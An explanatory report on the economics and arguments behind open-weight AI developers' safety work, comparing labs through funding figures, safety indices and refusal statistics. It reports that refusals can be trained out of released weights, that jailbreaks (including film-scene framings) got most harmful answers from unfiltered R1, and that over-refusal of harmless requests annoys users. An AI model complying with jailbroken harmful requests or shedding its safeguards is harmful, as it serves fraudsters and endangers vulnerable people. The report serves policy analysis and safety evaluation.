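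Given these figures, lack of money is a poor explanation for Venice's light restrictions. The $500,000 test from the earlier example would cost it about 0.7 percent of a year's revenue. Venice offers few refusals as a feature of its product. It says it builds in some safeguards against illegal activity and acknowledges that its light restrictions raise questions about misuse.

The published figures don't show how much of the $70 million depends on the missing refusals, because they don't separate out paying customers who mainly use the uncensored models. Venice promotes privacy at least as heavily, and says it stores conversations on the customer's own device. It offers more than 200 models, including closed models from OpenAI and Anthropic that customers can use anonymously. Someone who pays Venice for anonymous access to Claude wants privacy, and still gets Claude's refusals. Venice's cryptocurrency,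 whose price rose by more than 700 percent in the first half of 2026, attracts another kind of customer.

Smaller services charge too. Lin and colleagues identified 52 web applications that ran on uncensored open models, 37 of which offered sexual role-play. About 37 percent sold subscriptions, 35 percent sold credits, and the rest were free. One erotic role-play service had more than 14,000 active users and charged from $19.99 to $99.99 a month. Lin and colleagues could confirm only 183 paying accounts from users' posts in its chat forum, so its monthly income could have been anywhere from a few thousand dollars to a few hundred thousand.

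The more expensive subscriptions to that service included GPT-4, GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1, so customers who already had an uncensored model were paying extra for a more capable one. Similarly, 71 percent of the 52 applications also offered closed models or ordinary open ones. Permissive models attract some customers, but many of them evidently also want capability, which keeps them partly dependent on developers who do more safety work.

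The modifiers may receive little of this money. Of the 98 uncensored models behind these applications, 25 had licences that restrict commercial use, and 25 of the 52 applications were breaking such a licence. The creator of Dolphin found a paying client, but someone who publishes a single model under a non-commercial licence probably didn't make it permissive to avoid losing sales. For most modifiers, L is close to zero because they have no sales to lose. They may still want downloads, praise or a model for their own use, and a strict model might serve each of these aims less well.

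### Whether the demand reaches follower labs

The incentive argument is about labs such as DeepSeek, Moonshot and Mistral, which don't sell their models as uncensored. Some of the demand for permissive models reaches them anyway. DeepSeek's models handled 14.4 trillion tokens on OpenRouter in the year to November 2025, more than any other developer's open-weight models, and role-play appears to have made up most of that traffic. A DeepSeek manager who knew this would have reason to worry about a new refusal policy that interrupted users' stories.

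However, the revenue from a permissive model may not go to the lab that trained it. When a lab publishes its weights, any hosting company can run the model and charge for it, so role-play on a DeepSeek model doesn't necessarily earn DeepSeek anything. Venice's best-known model is built on a Mistral model, but Venice and the Dolphin team made the product that customers pay for. A follower lab has most to lose from refusals on its own website and paid service, where a dissatisfied customer stops paying the lab itself.

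A lab loses fewer users by training refusals into downloadable weights, because modifiers will soon release a version without them. People who want an uncensored Llama can have one, and Meta can still count them as users of its technology. These modified versions lower L for refusal training, but they also lower G, so an open-weight developer might skip the training even if it could do it without losing customers.

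Mistral's early models are the best evidence that a follower can profit from leaving safeguards out. Its first 7-billion-parameter model had no moderation built in, according to Lin and colleagues, and people downloaded it almost 20 million times. But Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a later model of about the same size, had nearly twice as many downloads, and Sokhansanj found that unmodified Qwen models complied with even fewer unsafe requests than Llama. The download counts come from slightly different dates and Qwen2.5 is more capable, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of safeguards on downloads. It does show that a follower can train a model to refuse and still have one of the world's most popular open models.

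Safeguards in a follower's model can also be weak for reasons other than marketing. One of the unmodified models Sokhansanj tested was a version of Qwen that DeepSeek had trained on the output of its R1 reasoning model. It complied with 39 percent of the unsafe requests, while none of the other unmodified models complied with more than 18 percent. Huang and colleagues saw a similar, unintended loss of safety when researchers trained a Qwen model to reason. DeepSeek may simply not have repaired the damage. Customers could hardly have known the model was permissive, since DeepSeek didn't advertise it as such.

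Followers' new customers increasingly use their models for technical work. On OpenRouter, programming and technology made up 39 percent of the traffic to Chinese open-weight models, compared with 33 percent for role-play. Across all models, programming grew from about 11 percent of tokens in early 2025 to more than half by November. Apart from security work, programmers seldom ask for anything that a well-made safeguard would block. A lab that wants these customers should worry more about refusing harmless coding requests than about refusals in general.

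Customers do change models easily, which the incentive argument depends on. Tunguz (2025), an investor who examined the OpenRouter figures, pointed out that most models lose 60 to 70 percent of their users within the first month. Those users may have left because of price, quality or a newer model, so we can't tell from this figure how many left because of refusals. It does mean that a lab whose model starts to annoy people has very little time to fix the problem.

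### What business buyers pay for

Tunguz writes that "enterprises pay for precision, consumers pay nothing for play." Venice's revenue shows that the claim about consumers is exaggerated, but the claim about enterprises matters to a follower lab that wants to make money. For most of the period that Aubakirova and colleagues studied, Anthropic took more than 60 percent of OpenRouter spending on programming, the largest category of use, even though its strict safeguards mean its models refuse some requests that uncensored ones accept.

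This doesn't show that safeguards attract buyers. Programmers may choose Anthropic's models and tolerate the occasional refusal because the models write better code. Aubakirova and colleagues think that closed models still set the standard in reliability and performance for regulated industries and large companies. A bank might value that reliability and never ask whether a model was tested for weapons risks. Traffic figures can't show whether buyers asked to see test results before signing.

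The Dolphin makers' pitch to businesses suggests some of what these customers dislike about the leading companies. The makers complain, in text carried by FriendliAI, that companies such as OpenAI control the system prompt, the standing instructions that shape a model's behavior, and can change or withdraw a model without warning. That can break a customer's software. A business that buys an uncensored model for this reason may still add strict rules of its own. A children's publisher and a security firm need a model to refuse different requests, and each might prefer to start from one that lets it choose.

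This suggests that a follower lab should let customers adjust its product's safeguards within limits. It could let a security firm analyze malware and a publisher block violence, while still refusing to help anyone with biological weapons. Designing such safeguards takes more skill than refusing everything or nothing, so the cost argument still applies in a different form. A lab that cannot build precise safeguards has to choose between annoying its customers and protecting too few people.

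Business customers could also make up the $200,000 a month that the strict lab lost, if twenty of them each paid $10,000 a month. Mistral, which sells to banks and ministries, is more likely to find such customers than a role-play website is. Bessen and colleagues' survey of start-ups suggested that demanding partners may change what a small firm does, but there is no comparable figure for how many contracts a follower lab has won by testing its models or lost by not testing them.

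## The view that the work is pointless or someone else's job

A lab may be able to afford safety work, and have customers who wouldn't mind it, but still see no reason to do it. In the rule G ≥ C + L, such a lab puts G near zero because it doesn't think the work would prevent any harm. Some developers reason that anyone can strip the safeguards from an open-weight model, or that equally capable models are already public. Others think that safety is the job of whoever builds a product on the model, or that refusals impose the developer's values on adults.

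### Anyone can remove the safeguards

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues wrote in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) that safeguards in open models are ineffective because users can train them away. Ion Stoica, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, told Hall that once capable models are freely available, restricting American developers is unlikely to keep malicious people elsewhere from getting comparable abilities.

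The argument is strongest against refusal training. Once one person removes a model's refusals and publishes the result, anyone can download it without special skill, so months of work on refusals may be effective only until the first modified copy appears. Researchers have proposed safeguards to survive retraining, but *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* warns against relying too heavily on them in their current state.

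But a modified copy without the refusals matters only to people who look for one. Someone planning a fraud might, but someone in a mental health crisis who types a question into an ordinary app almost certainly won't. Suppose a model's refusals would prevent 1,000 harmful answers a month if nobody removed them, and the people asking for 700 of those answers switch to a modified copy. The refusals still prevent the other 300. They are worthless only if nearly everyone switches, for every kind of harm.

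Most people seem to keep the defaults. In Sokhansanj's download counts, thousands of uncensored repositories together had barely more downloads than one ordinary Qwen model. This evidence is indirect, since one determined criminal can do more damage than a million ordinary users, but it suggests that a follower lab's choices determine what most of its users get.

Developers can also leave dangerous material out of the training text, as O'Brien and colleagues did. This filtering holds up much longer against retraining than refusals do. Stephen Casper, one of those researchers, argues in *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models* that some existing methods can meaningfully reduce the risks of open-weight models. A developer who really believes that refusals are futile should be more interested in filtering, at least if they train models from scratch.

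Open-weight developers should also be more interested in testing. A company that hosts its own model can withdraw it after discovering a problem, but nobody can recall weights that people have already downloaded. An open-weight developer therefore has to find out before release what the model can do without its refusals.

### Similar models are already public

*Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) reports that Meta's 2025 safety framework calls a model's risk critical only if some catastrophe would not happen without that model. The risk from a model that trails its public rivals could hardly ever count as critical by this standard. The underlying idea, marginal risk, is reasonable up to a point. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) accepts that a model adds minimal risk if it only reproduces abilities that are already cheap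 and easy to get.

Showing that this is true of a given model takes some work. Kapoor and colleagues set out six steps:

1. Name the threat, including who would carry it out and with what resources.
2. Estimate how much of that risk exists without open models.
3. Describe the defenses that already exist.
4. Look for evidence that open models add to the risk despite those defenses.
5. Consider how easily defenders could respond to the addition.
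6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

They checked seven earlier studies of misuse against these steps and found the analysis incomplete in six. Those six studies could not show on their own that open models had increased the risk, although the gaps did not make them wrong.

Kapoor and colleagues then assessed two threats themselves. They judged the marginal risk low for automated searches for software flaws, because attackers had used such tools for years and defenders could use the new ones too. They judged it considerable for fake sexual images of real people: Photoshop had long made such images possible, but a fine-tuned open model lets someone with no skill make them of a specific person, and some of these models run on a phone. Older tools existed in both cases, so the existence of an older tool doesn't by itself show that the marginal risk is low.

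An assessment can also go out of date. The low rating for software flaws dates from February 2024, and Kapoor and colleagues said it assumed that better models would not dramatically change the balance between attackers and defenders. An OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face in 2026, so anyone who still relies on that rating needs an updated assessment.

The argument gets weaker as a follower lab catches up. A lab two years behind the leaders can point to many open models that do everything its own model does, but a lab three months behind may be able to point only to closed models, whose owners screen requests and can close accounts. If that lab publishes its weights, it offers roughly the same abilities without the screening. Its model should therefore be compared with what a malicious person could already get without working safeguards. Kapoor and colleagues caution that closed models'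 safeguards fail too, so the difference may be smaller than it looks. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* recommends the most intensive testing for open models that exceed the best closed ones.

A lab can't know whether its model adds anything dangerous without testing it, so believing that it doesn't is a poor reason to skip the test. If a test supports that belief, the lab might have a good reason to skip expensive safeguards.

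The argument also fails when many developers use it at once. Suppose that each new release raises the risk of some attack by 2 percent over the riskiest model already available, and that every developer considers 2 percent acceptable. After 20 releases, the risk has grown by about 49 percent (1.02²⁰ ≈ 1.49). The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) calls this a "boiling frog" scenario and recommends setting a tolerable level of total risk first. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes the problem as worst for open-weight models, because a closed model's owner can withdraw it quickly if the comparison turns out to be wrong. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* recommends that developers state whether they are comparing a model with the world before modern AI or with the models already available.

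If two labs release similar models in the same week, each can correctly say that its own release added no harm because the other lab's model was available anyway. Williams and colleagues compare this with a worker who got cancer after a career in five asbestos mines, when exposure at any two was enough to cause it. Each mine owner could say the worker would have fallen ill anyway, but courts in some places would hold all of them liable.

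The leading companies make a similar argument about other developers. In October 2025 Anthropic's policy allowed it to lower its safeguards if another developer passed a danger threshold without equivalent protection. OpenAI's policy also allowed this, but only if the total risk did not rise meaningfully and OpenAI stayed more protective than the other developer. So a follower can cite the leaders' abilities to justify weak safeguards, which a leader can then cite to justify weakening its own.

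Williams and colleagues also explain why a second unsafe model can add risk even if it is no more capable than the first. Criminals may not have heard of the first model, may find it hard to switch to it, or may get more from using the two together. Accidents also increase with the number of people exposed. If one popular chatbot gives bad advice to suicidal users, a second chatbot that does the same will reach more of them.

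### The deployer should handle safety

Mistral released its first model in September 2023 as a shared file that would be almost impossible to delete from the internet. The safety researcher Paul Röttger compiled 178 questions with the model's answers. According to 404 Media's *$260 Million AI Company Releases Undeletable Chatbot That Gives Detailed Instructions*, the model gave instructions for suicide and for killing a spouse, although it refused some requests. Mistral AI's release page, *Mistral 7B* (2023), describes the chat version as a quick demonstration with no "moderation mechanism". 404 Media found that Mistral added this notice only after Röttger had posted about the model's answers.

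Arthur Mensch, one of Mistral's founders, defended the release a few days later. Sifted's *It is up to developers — not builders — to make AI safe* (2023) quotes him as saying "It was not a mistake". He compared a model to a programming language, which people can use to write ordinary software or malware, and said whoever makes the application was responsible for safe distribution. He argued that the best way to make a model safe was to build one that could answer anything and then instruct it on what not to answer, and that companies like Mistral should provide the tools for this.

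Mensch had a point about context, since a company that builds a security tool or a mental health site knows better than Mistral what its product should refuse. But Röttger's main complaint was that Mistral had not mentioned safety at all, so nobody could tell whether it had run no safety tests or had run some and decided not to publish the results. Money was hardly the obstacle, since Mistral had raised €105 million four weeks after it was founded, and a single outsider could put 178 questions to the model.

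Mistral later provided moderation tools. Mistral AI's *Mistral Moderation API* (2024), published thirteen months after the company's first model, announced a service that sorts text into nine categories of undesirable content. *Shieldstral* (2026) describes a small model that lets each operator write its own rules as yes-or-no questions, such as whether a message promotes violence. The model scores each question between 0 and 1, and a score above 0.5 normally counts as a yes. In tests on text, the model matched or beat others nearly seven times its size.

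These tools fit what Mensch said in 2023, but they leave out the work a deployer is least able to do. A company that builds a customer service bot can block rude messages, but it can't easily find out whether the underlying model would help someone make a pathogen. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, July 2025) noted that Mistral had reportedly committed to the European Union's voluntary code for general-purpose AI, but that its published safety framework covered only input screening, without further tests of dangerous abilities.

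DeepSeek has measured how much R1's safety depends on the deployer. In *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Nature, 2025), Guo, Yang and colleagues compared the R1 model on its own with R1 behind the filter that DeepSeek runs on its hosted service. The filter checks each question against a list of keywords. If it finds a match, it sends the exchange to another DeepSeek model along with written safety standards, and that model decides whether to withdraw the answer.

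The researchers wrote 1,120 questions in Chinese and English covering 28 kinds of harm. They combined the questions with jailbreaks, wordings designed to get around a model's safeguards. GPT-4o judged the answers and agreed with human judges on more than 95 percent of a sample.

| System | Unsafe answers, plain questions | Refusals, plain questions | Unsafe answers, jailbreaks | Refusals, jailbreaks |
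|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 alone | 25.2% | 5.6% | 85.9% | 1.9% |
| R1 with DeepSeek's filter | 8.5% | 27.3% | 4.3% | 87.3% |
| GPT-4o | 22.0% | 17.1% | 30.4% | 57.3% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 10.7% | 3.6% | 26.2% | 21.9% |

The figures for GPT-4o and Claude include any screening by OpenAI and Anthropic, so the fair comparison is with the filtered version of R1. That version did well, though mostly by refusing. Without the filter, R1 gave an unsafe answer to 86 percent of the jailbreak questions, and people who download the model get it without the filter.

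Guo and colleagues advise anyone who offers R1 as a service to install similar controls, and they published the instructions for their reviewing model. This is a more responsible way to leave safety work to deployers than Mistral's in 2023. But DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, and the paper uses comparison figures from that April, so early users did not have these results. Many deployers also aren't ready to take on that work, since most of those in Gao and colleagues' survey lacked adequate monitoring systems. A criminal who runs the model at home is also its deployer, and has no reason to install a filter.

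Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has settled how developers and users of open models should divide responsibility. They recommend that developers publish what they have done and what they expect deployers to do. Publishing this takes very little work, so a developer who says safety is the deployer's job has no good excuse for not doing it.

### Refusals impose the developer's values

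Eric Hartford, creator of the Dolphin models, argued in 2023 that American culture isn't the only one, that refusals get in the way of legitimate work such as writing novels, and that software on his own computer should do what he asks. Nous Research says its Hermes series is meant to align models to the user and give the user control, and it publishes a benchmark that measures how often models refuse. Mistral AI says on its website that application developers should be able to choose their own guardrails and tone instead of depending on the "biases of black-box model providers".

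Kapoor and colleagues argue that people increasingly get information through AI models, and that the developer of a closed model alone decides what output to allow for all its users. Open models let more people make that decision. Refusals can also block useful research. For example, one team chose models without safety filters because it wanted to simulate online behavior, including abusive remarks.

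This is a good objection to many refusals. Adults can reasonably resent a model that won't write a sex scene or discuss Tiananmen Square, and a developer in Paris or San Francisco has no special authority over either. The objection is much weaker when a refusal protects someone else, such as the target of a fraud, who never agreed to the user's idea of freedom. It also doesn't apply to testing, which doesn't restrict what adults can do.

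A model that refuses nothing also reflects its maker's values. 404 Media pointed out that someone who asked Google how to kill his wife would see a domestic violence hotline as the first result, and that people have largely accepted such restrictions for years. Safeguards that users can adjust within limits would address much of the objection, and Hartford and Nous could support them and still hold that users should be in control.

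### Sincere and convenient beliefs

All these beliefs can save a developer money or bring it users, so it is reasonable to ask whether the developer really holds them. But a manager may sincerely believe something that also suits the company. Williams and colleagues warn that institutional bias and competitive pressure can distort how companies judge their own safeguards and their rivals'.

The safety work that this belief doesn't excuse can help show whether a developer holds it sincerely. A developer that thinks refusals in open-weight models are futile still has reason to screen requests on its own website. DeepSeek did this with R1, which suggests that it didn't consider safeguards pointless in general. A lab that argues its model adds little risk beyond existing ones should be able to name the models it compared its own with and say what result would have made it delay the release. If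 it has never made the comparison, the belief is probably an excuse.

A stated belief is also better evidence of someone's motives when they gain little from it. Venice earns money from models that seldom refuse, so its statements about freedom are weak evidence of its motives. A hobbyist who gives such models away has less to gain and is easier to believe. Mistral's moderation tools are harder to interpret, because they match what Mensch said in 2023 but are also useful to paying customers.

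Money won't change the mind of someone who sincerely thinks the work is pointless or wrong. To see why, split G into S, the gain from extra sales and avoided penalties, and H, the harm that the developer thinks the work would prevent. The developer then does the work only if

S + H ≥ C + L.

A developer who thinks a safeguard is futile sets H at zero, and one who thinks refusals are harmful sets it below zero. A subsidy lowers C but doesn't change S or H. A developer who thinks a test is useless might still run it as a favor if it took no effort, but one who objects to refusals would turn down refusal training even if it were free.

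Higher demand for safety would raise S only for developers who have something to sell, so it wouldn't affect a hobbyist who gives uncensored models away. A company might add safeguards it considers pointless because a bank insists on them, but it would add only the ones the bank knew to ask for. A developer who objected strongly enough would refuse the bank's business. Some start-ups in Bessen and colleagues' survey had turned down business on principle, and people who object to safeguards could do the same.

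Evidence might persuade some labs to do safety work when money doesn't. A lab that sincerely believes its model adds no risk should change its mind if a test finds that the model helps beginners with dangerous tasks more than any other public model does. But if a lab believes that adults have a right to a model that never refuses, no test could settle the question.

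## Do richer developers do more safety work?

If money is the main obstacle to safety work, richer developers should do more of it, and a company that raises a lot of money should soon increase its safety work. Some evidence fits this prediction. The OECD (2025) analysed reports on risk management that companies and research institutions had submitted voluntarily under a G7 code of conduct, and found that larger technology firms tended to have more advanced practices, particularly for assessing risks to society as a whole.

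But a rich company that does little safety work has no reason to volunteer a report about it, so the OECD probably heard from the more careful large firms. Comparisons that include reluctant companies show a much weaker link between a company's wealth and its safety work.

### Chinese start-ups and Chinese giants

SemiAnalysis, a technology research firm in California, reviewed 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies released between 2021 and mid-September 2026. It could match a published safety result to only 31 of them, and only nine had one at or before launch. It found no safety disclosure of any kind for 813 (summarized in China Economic Review, *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models*, 2026).

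Five of the companies are start-ups and four are large, established technology companies, so the review allows a direct test of the prediction.

| Developers | Releases | Releases with a published safety result | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start-ups (DeepSeek, Moonshot, Zhipu, MiniMax, StepFun) | 317 | 20 | 6.3% |
| Large companies (Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu) | 540 | 11 | 2.0% |
| Large companies without Alibaba | 302 | 4 | 1.3% |

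The start-ups published results for about three times as large a share of their releases as the large companies did. The ratio rises to nearly five without Alibaba, which could have distorted the comparison because its count includes every size of each model. A model released in six sizes with no published results, for example, would count as six releases without results.

These ratios are rough. A company usually has one policy on publishing, so the review is closer to a sample of nine companies than of 857 models, and a single diligent start-up could account for most of the 20 results. DeepSeek, Moonshot and StepFun all started in 2023, while the large companies' totals include models from years when hardly anyone published safety tests. Large companies may also release more minor models that need little testing. Even so, if money were the main obstacle, the large companies should have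 published safety results for a larger share of their models than the start-ups did.

The cost would have been small for the large companies. If each of their 529 releases without a published result had needed the $500,000 test from the earlier example, the total would have been about $265 million over nearly six years. The four companies sharing that cost together take in hundreds of billions of dollars a year.

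The review measures what companies published, and they may have tested much more. Chinese companies can register their models for safety assessments run by the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a state research institute. According to *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*, an issue of ChinAI, a newsletter that translates Chinese writing on AI, the institute planned to test the models in June and July, then issue certificates and publicize the results. A large company may also test a model for its own use or for a regulator and see no benefit in telling the public.

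A start-up has more reason to publish safety tests than a large company does. A foreign bank that has never heard of StepFun may want evidence that StepFun's model is safe, and investors may want it too. Zhipu and MiniMax both listed their shares in Hong Kong in January 2026. Tencent already has more than a billion users and doesn't need published tests to become known. If this explains the difference, start-ups publish more because a published test can win them business, which gives them a higher G, and not because they are more conscientious. That still counts against the idea that who publishes depends on money.

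### How nine companies score

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers more kinds of safety work and includes American and European companies. The institute is an American non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks, especially from AI. Its staff surveyed the companies and collected evidence up to June 3, 2026, on 37 indicators. Seven outside experts graded the areas they knew best, and the institute averaged their grades. The overall score uses the American university scale, where an A is 4.0 and an F is 0.

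| Company | Overall score | Risk assessment | Safety frameworks | Current harms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | B- | B- |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C+ | C+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C+ | C | C |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | C- | D- |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 0.88 | F | D- | C- |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | F | D- | C- |
| xAI | 0.65 | D- | D | F |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | F | D- |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | F | F |

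"Risk assessment" covers tests for dangerous abilities and outside checks on them. A safety framework is a company's document setting out which risks it will watch for and what it will do if a model becomes too dangerous. "Current harms" combines scores on safety benchmarks with real incidents, privacy and military use. The table leaves out the Index's other three areas: governance, information sharing, and plans for controlling future AI that might match or exceed human abilities.

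Money doesn't explain the order of the table very well, although the four highest scores belong to very rich companies and Mistral comes last. Google and Meta were far richer than Anthropic for years, and both score lower. Alibaba is one of the largest companies in China, yet it scores almost exactly the same as Zhipu, a start-up with a small fraction of its revenue. Meta rose from sixth place to fourth between the last two editions, but it was one of the world's most profitable companies throughout.

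The law may explain part of the pattern. All five American companies had published safety frameworks, but by the institute's count neither Mistral nor any of the Chinese companies had. If a developer of the most capable models has more than $500 million in annual revenue, California's SB 53 requires it to publish a summary of its catastrophic risk assessments when it releases a model. New York and Illinois have passed similar laws. These laws would link wealth to published tests even if poorer companies could afford the same tests.

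The institute found no binding national rule in China that required tests for dangerous abilities, though a government framework recommends regular safety testing. That may be why Alibaba got an F for risk assessment but a C- for current harms, where one reviewer found its benchmark results stronger than expected. Alibaba evidently has people who can make a model behave safely, so cost does not easily explain the F. Nor does a wish to please users who want permissive models, because users never notice tests for dangerous abilities. The company may have run these tests privately, or it may see no benefit in them while no regulator or customer asks for them.

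The Index relies mostly on what companies publish, and the institute acknowledges that it often can't distinguish poor practice from poor transparency. Only Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Zhipu answered its survey, which gave companies a chance to describe unpublished work. The Index also reflects the institute's strong opinions. One indicator is whether a company endorsed a 2025 statement that called for a ban on developing superintelligence, and a company like Mistral, whose leaders play down such risks, was bound to do badly on it. But all six of the lower-ranked companies got an F for their plans to control future AI, so that area does little to explain the differences among them.

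More money hasn't made the leaders keep their promises either. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports the Index's finding that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause development if a model became too dangerous. Some made their commitments depend on what competitors do. A leading company that paused alone would lose business to rivals, and a bigger budget doesn't reduce that loss, which is L in the rule.

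### xAI had the money

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, is the clearest case of a rich developer with a weak safety record. In July 2025 it released Grok 4, then one of the most capable models in the world, without a safety report. Researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic criticized the omission in public. xAI had just raised about $10 billion in debt and shares, so it could have paid for almost any safety test that existed.

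xAI published a short report on Grok 4 about six weeks later. A company that can produce a report six weeks after a launch could presumably have produced it beforehand by starting sooner or waiting a little. In a race to release the best model, though, six weeks may seem expensive. That cost comes under L, because customers may go elsewhere while they wait, and having more money doesn't necessarily make the wait shorter.

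xAI was quicker with a later model. When it released Grok 4.1 in November 2025, it published results on biology, chemistry and hacking, mostly from standard tests that other people had designed. According to the Future of Life Institute, the report didn't say which level of risk the model had reached under xAI's own framework. It also had no data on whether Grok could speed up AI research, one of what a reviewer called "gaping holes". The framework itself doesn't say who decides what happens when a model crosses a threshold, so the thresholds are, in the reviewers' words, "effectively non-binding".

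In January 2026 xAI raised another $20 billion. Around the same time, regulators in several countries began investigating it because people were using Grok to make sexual images of real women and children. xAI restricted the feature. In the next Index, published in July, xAI fell from fourth place to seventh. For the first time, it had not returned the institute's survey, and the institute found no evidence of a meaningful safety team.

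xAI's fall in rank somewhat exaggerates the change. The Future of Life Institute stopped collecting evidence for the previous edition, *AI Safety Index* (2025), on November 8, 2025, before Grok 4.1 came out. The 2026 edition added indicators for serious incidents and military use. xAI looked bad on serious incidents and had promised to supply the military "without ideological constraints", so it might have ranked low a year earlier if those indicators had existed. But xAI became much richer between the two editions, and the institute found no sign that the money had gone into safety.

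xAI still did better than several poorer companies on tests and frameworks. Its D- for risk assessment is above the F that Zhipu, DeepSeek and Mistral received, and it has published a framework when they have not. What brought it down was mainly the harm its product did and the way it runs itself. This mixture fits a company that will publish inexpensive tests but doesn't want to restrict a product that it advertises as less inhibited than its rivals.

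### How many people work on safety

Staff numbers might show what companies choose to spend on safety, but few companies publish them. Most estimates come from former employees and journalists, who count different things. In August 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told Fortune that about 30 people at the company had worked on the long-term safety of highly capable AI and that only about 16 remained. His estimate excludes staff who handle everyday misuse, such as spam or requests for malware. It is also more than two years old, and OpenAI has grown much larger since.

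The Washington Post reported in February 2026 that xAI's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025, while OpenAI and other competitors had dozens. If each researcher costs $1 million a year, including computing time, a team of 30 costs $30 million a year. That is 0.15 percent of the $20 billion that xAI raised and about 1.5 percent of Mistral's €1.7 billion funding round. A start-up with $50 million would spend all of it on such a team in less than two years. Cost is therefore a believable reason for a small start-up to have few safety staff, but a poor one for xAI or Mistral.

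Safety researchers need computing power to do their work. In 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured so far to a team studying how to control AI systems smarter than people. Fortune reported in May 2024 that the company had repeatedly turned down the team's requests and never delivered the promised share. The team lacked resources even though OpenAI had plenty. B in the rule is what the whole company could spend, so this was still a choice.

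Zhipu's answers to the Future of Life Institute suggest that a smaller developer can at least set up emergency procedures. Zhipu said it had tested replacing a faulty model with an earlier version worldwide within 12 hours, held a live emergency drill in the past year, and put a named person in charge of responding to incidents. The institute couldn't verify these answers, and they describe emergency planning, which costs much less than expert testing. Zhipu also said it had an internal plan for keeping very advanced AI under control but hadn't published it because the field was changing so fast.

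### Non-profits with good records

Ai2, a non-profit research institute in Seattle founded by Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen, released its Olmo 3 models in November 2025. The larger has 32 billion parameters. Ai2 published the training data and code along with the models, including the examples it used to teach them when to refuse. It also published scores on a range of safety tests, some of which check whether a model refuses harmful requests and some whether it wrongly refuses harmless ones. Outsiders can therefore check Ai2's work in much more detail than OpenAI's.

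Two Swiss universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre released Apertus two months earlier, in versions with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. The team left out text from websites whose owners had asked AI companies not to collect it, including text collected before the request. It also removed personal data and toxic text, trained the model to be less likely to repeat passages word for word, and published its methods and safety results. Much of this work protects privacy and copyright and has little to do with weapons or hacking.

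Both developers have substantial resources. The Swiss team had a public supercomputer with thousands of Nvidia chips, and Ai2 won $152 million in support from the US National Science Foundation and Nvidia in August 2025. Ai2's $152 million is less than a tenth of what Mistral raised in one funding round a month later.

Unlike Mistral, these non-profits have no subscribers who will leave if a model refuses to write an erotic story, so L is close to zero. They also gain more from publishing, because university researchers need publications and public funders may want to see that a model respects privacy law. Their example shows that a developer with modest funds can filter data, train refusals and publish the results when it has nothing to lose by doing so, but it doesn't show that a company could do the same without losing business.

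### Similar companies, very different safeguards

Tests by outsiders can show how a model behaves even when its developer publishes nothing. *The Chinese AI Surge* (Kerravala, 2025) reports tests of several Chinese models by Holistic AI, a San Francisco company. Holistic AI gave each model about 300 prompts, including harmful and unethical requests, requests that touched on usage policies, and neutral ones. It measured how often the model answered safely and how often it resisted jailbreaks, such as requests framed as part of a film scene.

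| Model | Developer | Safe answers | Jailbreaks resisted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 | Anthropic | Over 99% | 100% |
| MiniMax M2 | MiniMax | Over 99% | 100% |
| GPT-4.5 | OpenAI | Over 99% | 97% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 Exp | DeepSeek | 94% | 87% |
| Qwen3 VL 32B | Alibaba | 94% | 84% |
| Kimi K2 | Moonshot | 81% | 42% |
| QwQ-32B | Alibaba | 87% | 32% |

MiniMax and Moonshot were both Chinese start-ups worth a few billion dollars when these models came out, but MiniMax's model did as well as the American ones, while Moonshot's failed more than half of the jailbreak tests. The gap between Alibaba's two models was almost as large. One resisted 84 percent of jailbreaks and the other only 32 percent, a difference that the company's budget can't explain.

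QwQ is a reasoning model, and Huang and colleagues showed that training a model to reason can damage its safeguards. But MiniMax M2 is also a reasoning model and has strong refusals, so the damage is evidently avoidable. MiniMax says M2 costs 8 percent as much to use as Anthropic's Claude Sonnet and runs twice as fast, which suggests that strong refusals needn't make a model expensive.

MiniMax also fits poorly with the view that followers leave safeguards out to attract users. It runs Talkie, a popular app in which people chat with fictional characters, so it has a direct interest in role-play, yet it trained M2 to refuse harmful requests reliably. But the company might use different settings in the app, and nobody can tell from these tests whether M2 also refuses harmless stories, because a model that refused everything would have scored 100 percent on both measures.

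Holistic AI sells tools that businesses use to control AI models, and Kerravala's article recommends its platform for making open models safe enough to use. The company therefore benefits from a finding that Chinese models are cheap and capable but vary widely in safety. The figures may still be right, and the company could have frightened customers more by giving MiniMax a lower score. But the article doesn't give the number of jailbreak attempts, so small differences, such as 87 against 84 percent, may be due to chance.

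The neutral prompts also make the safe-answer figures look better. If 100 of Kimi K2's 300 prompts were neutral and it answered all of them safely, its 57 unsafe answers came from the other 200. Its failure rate on difficult requests would then be 28.5 percent, rather than the 19 percent implied by the table.

### Tests that only rich companies have published

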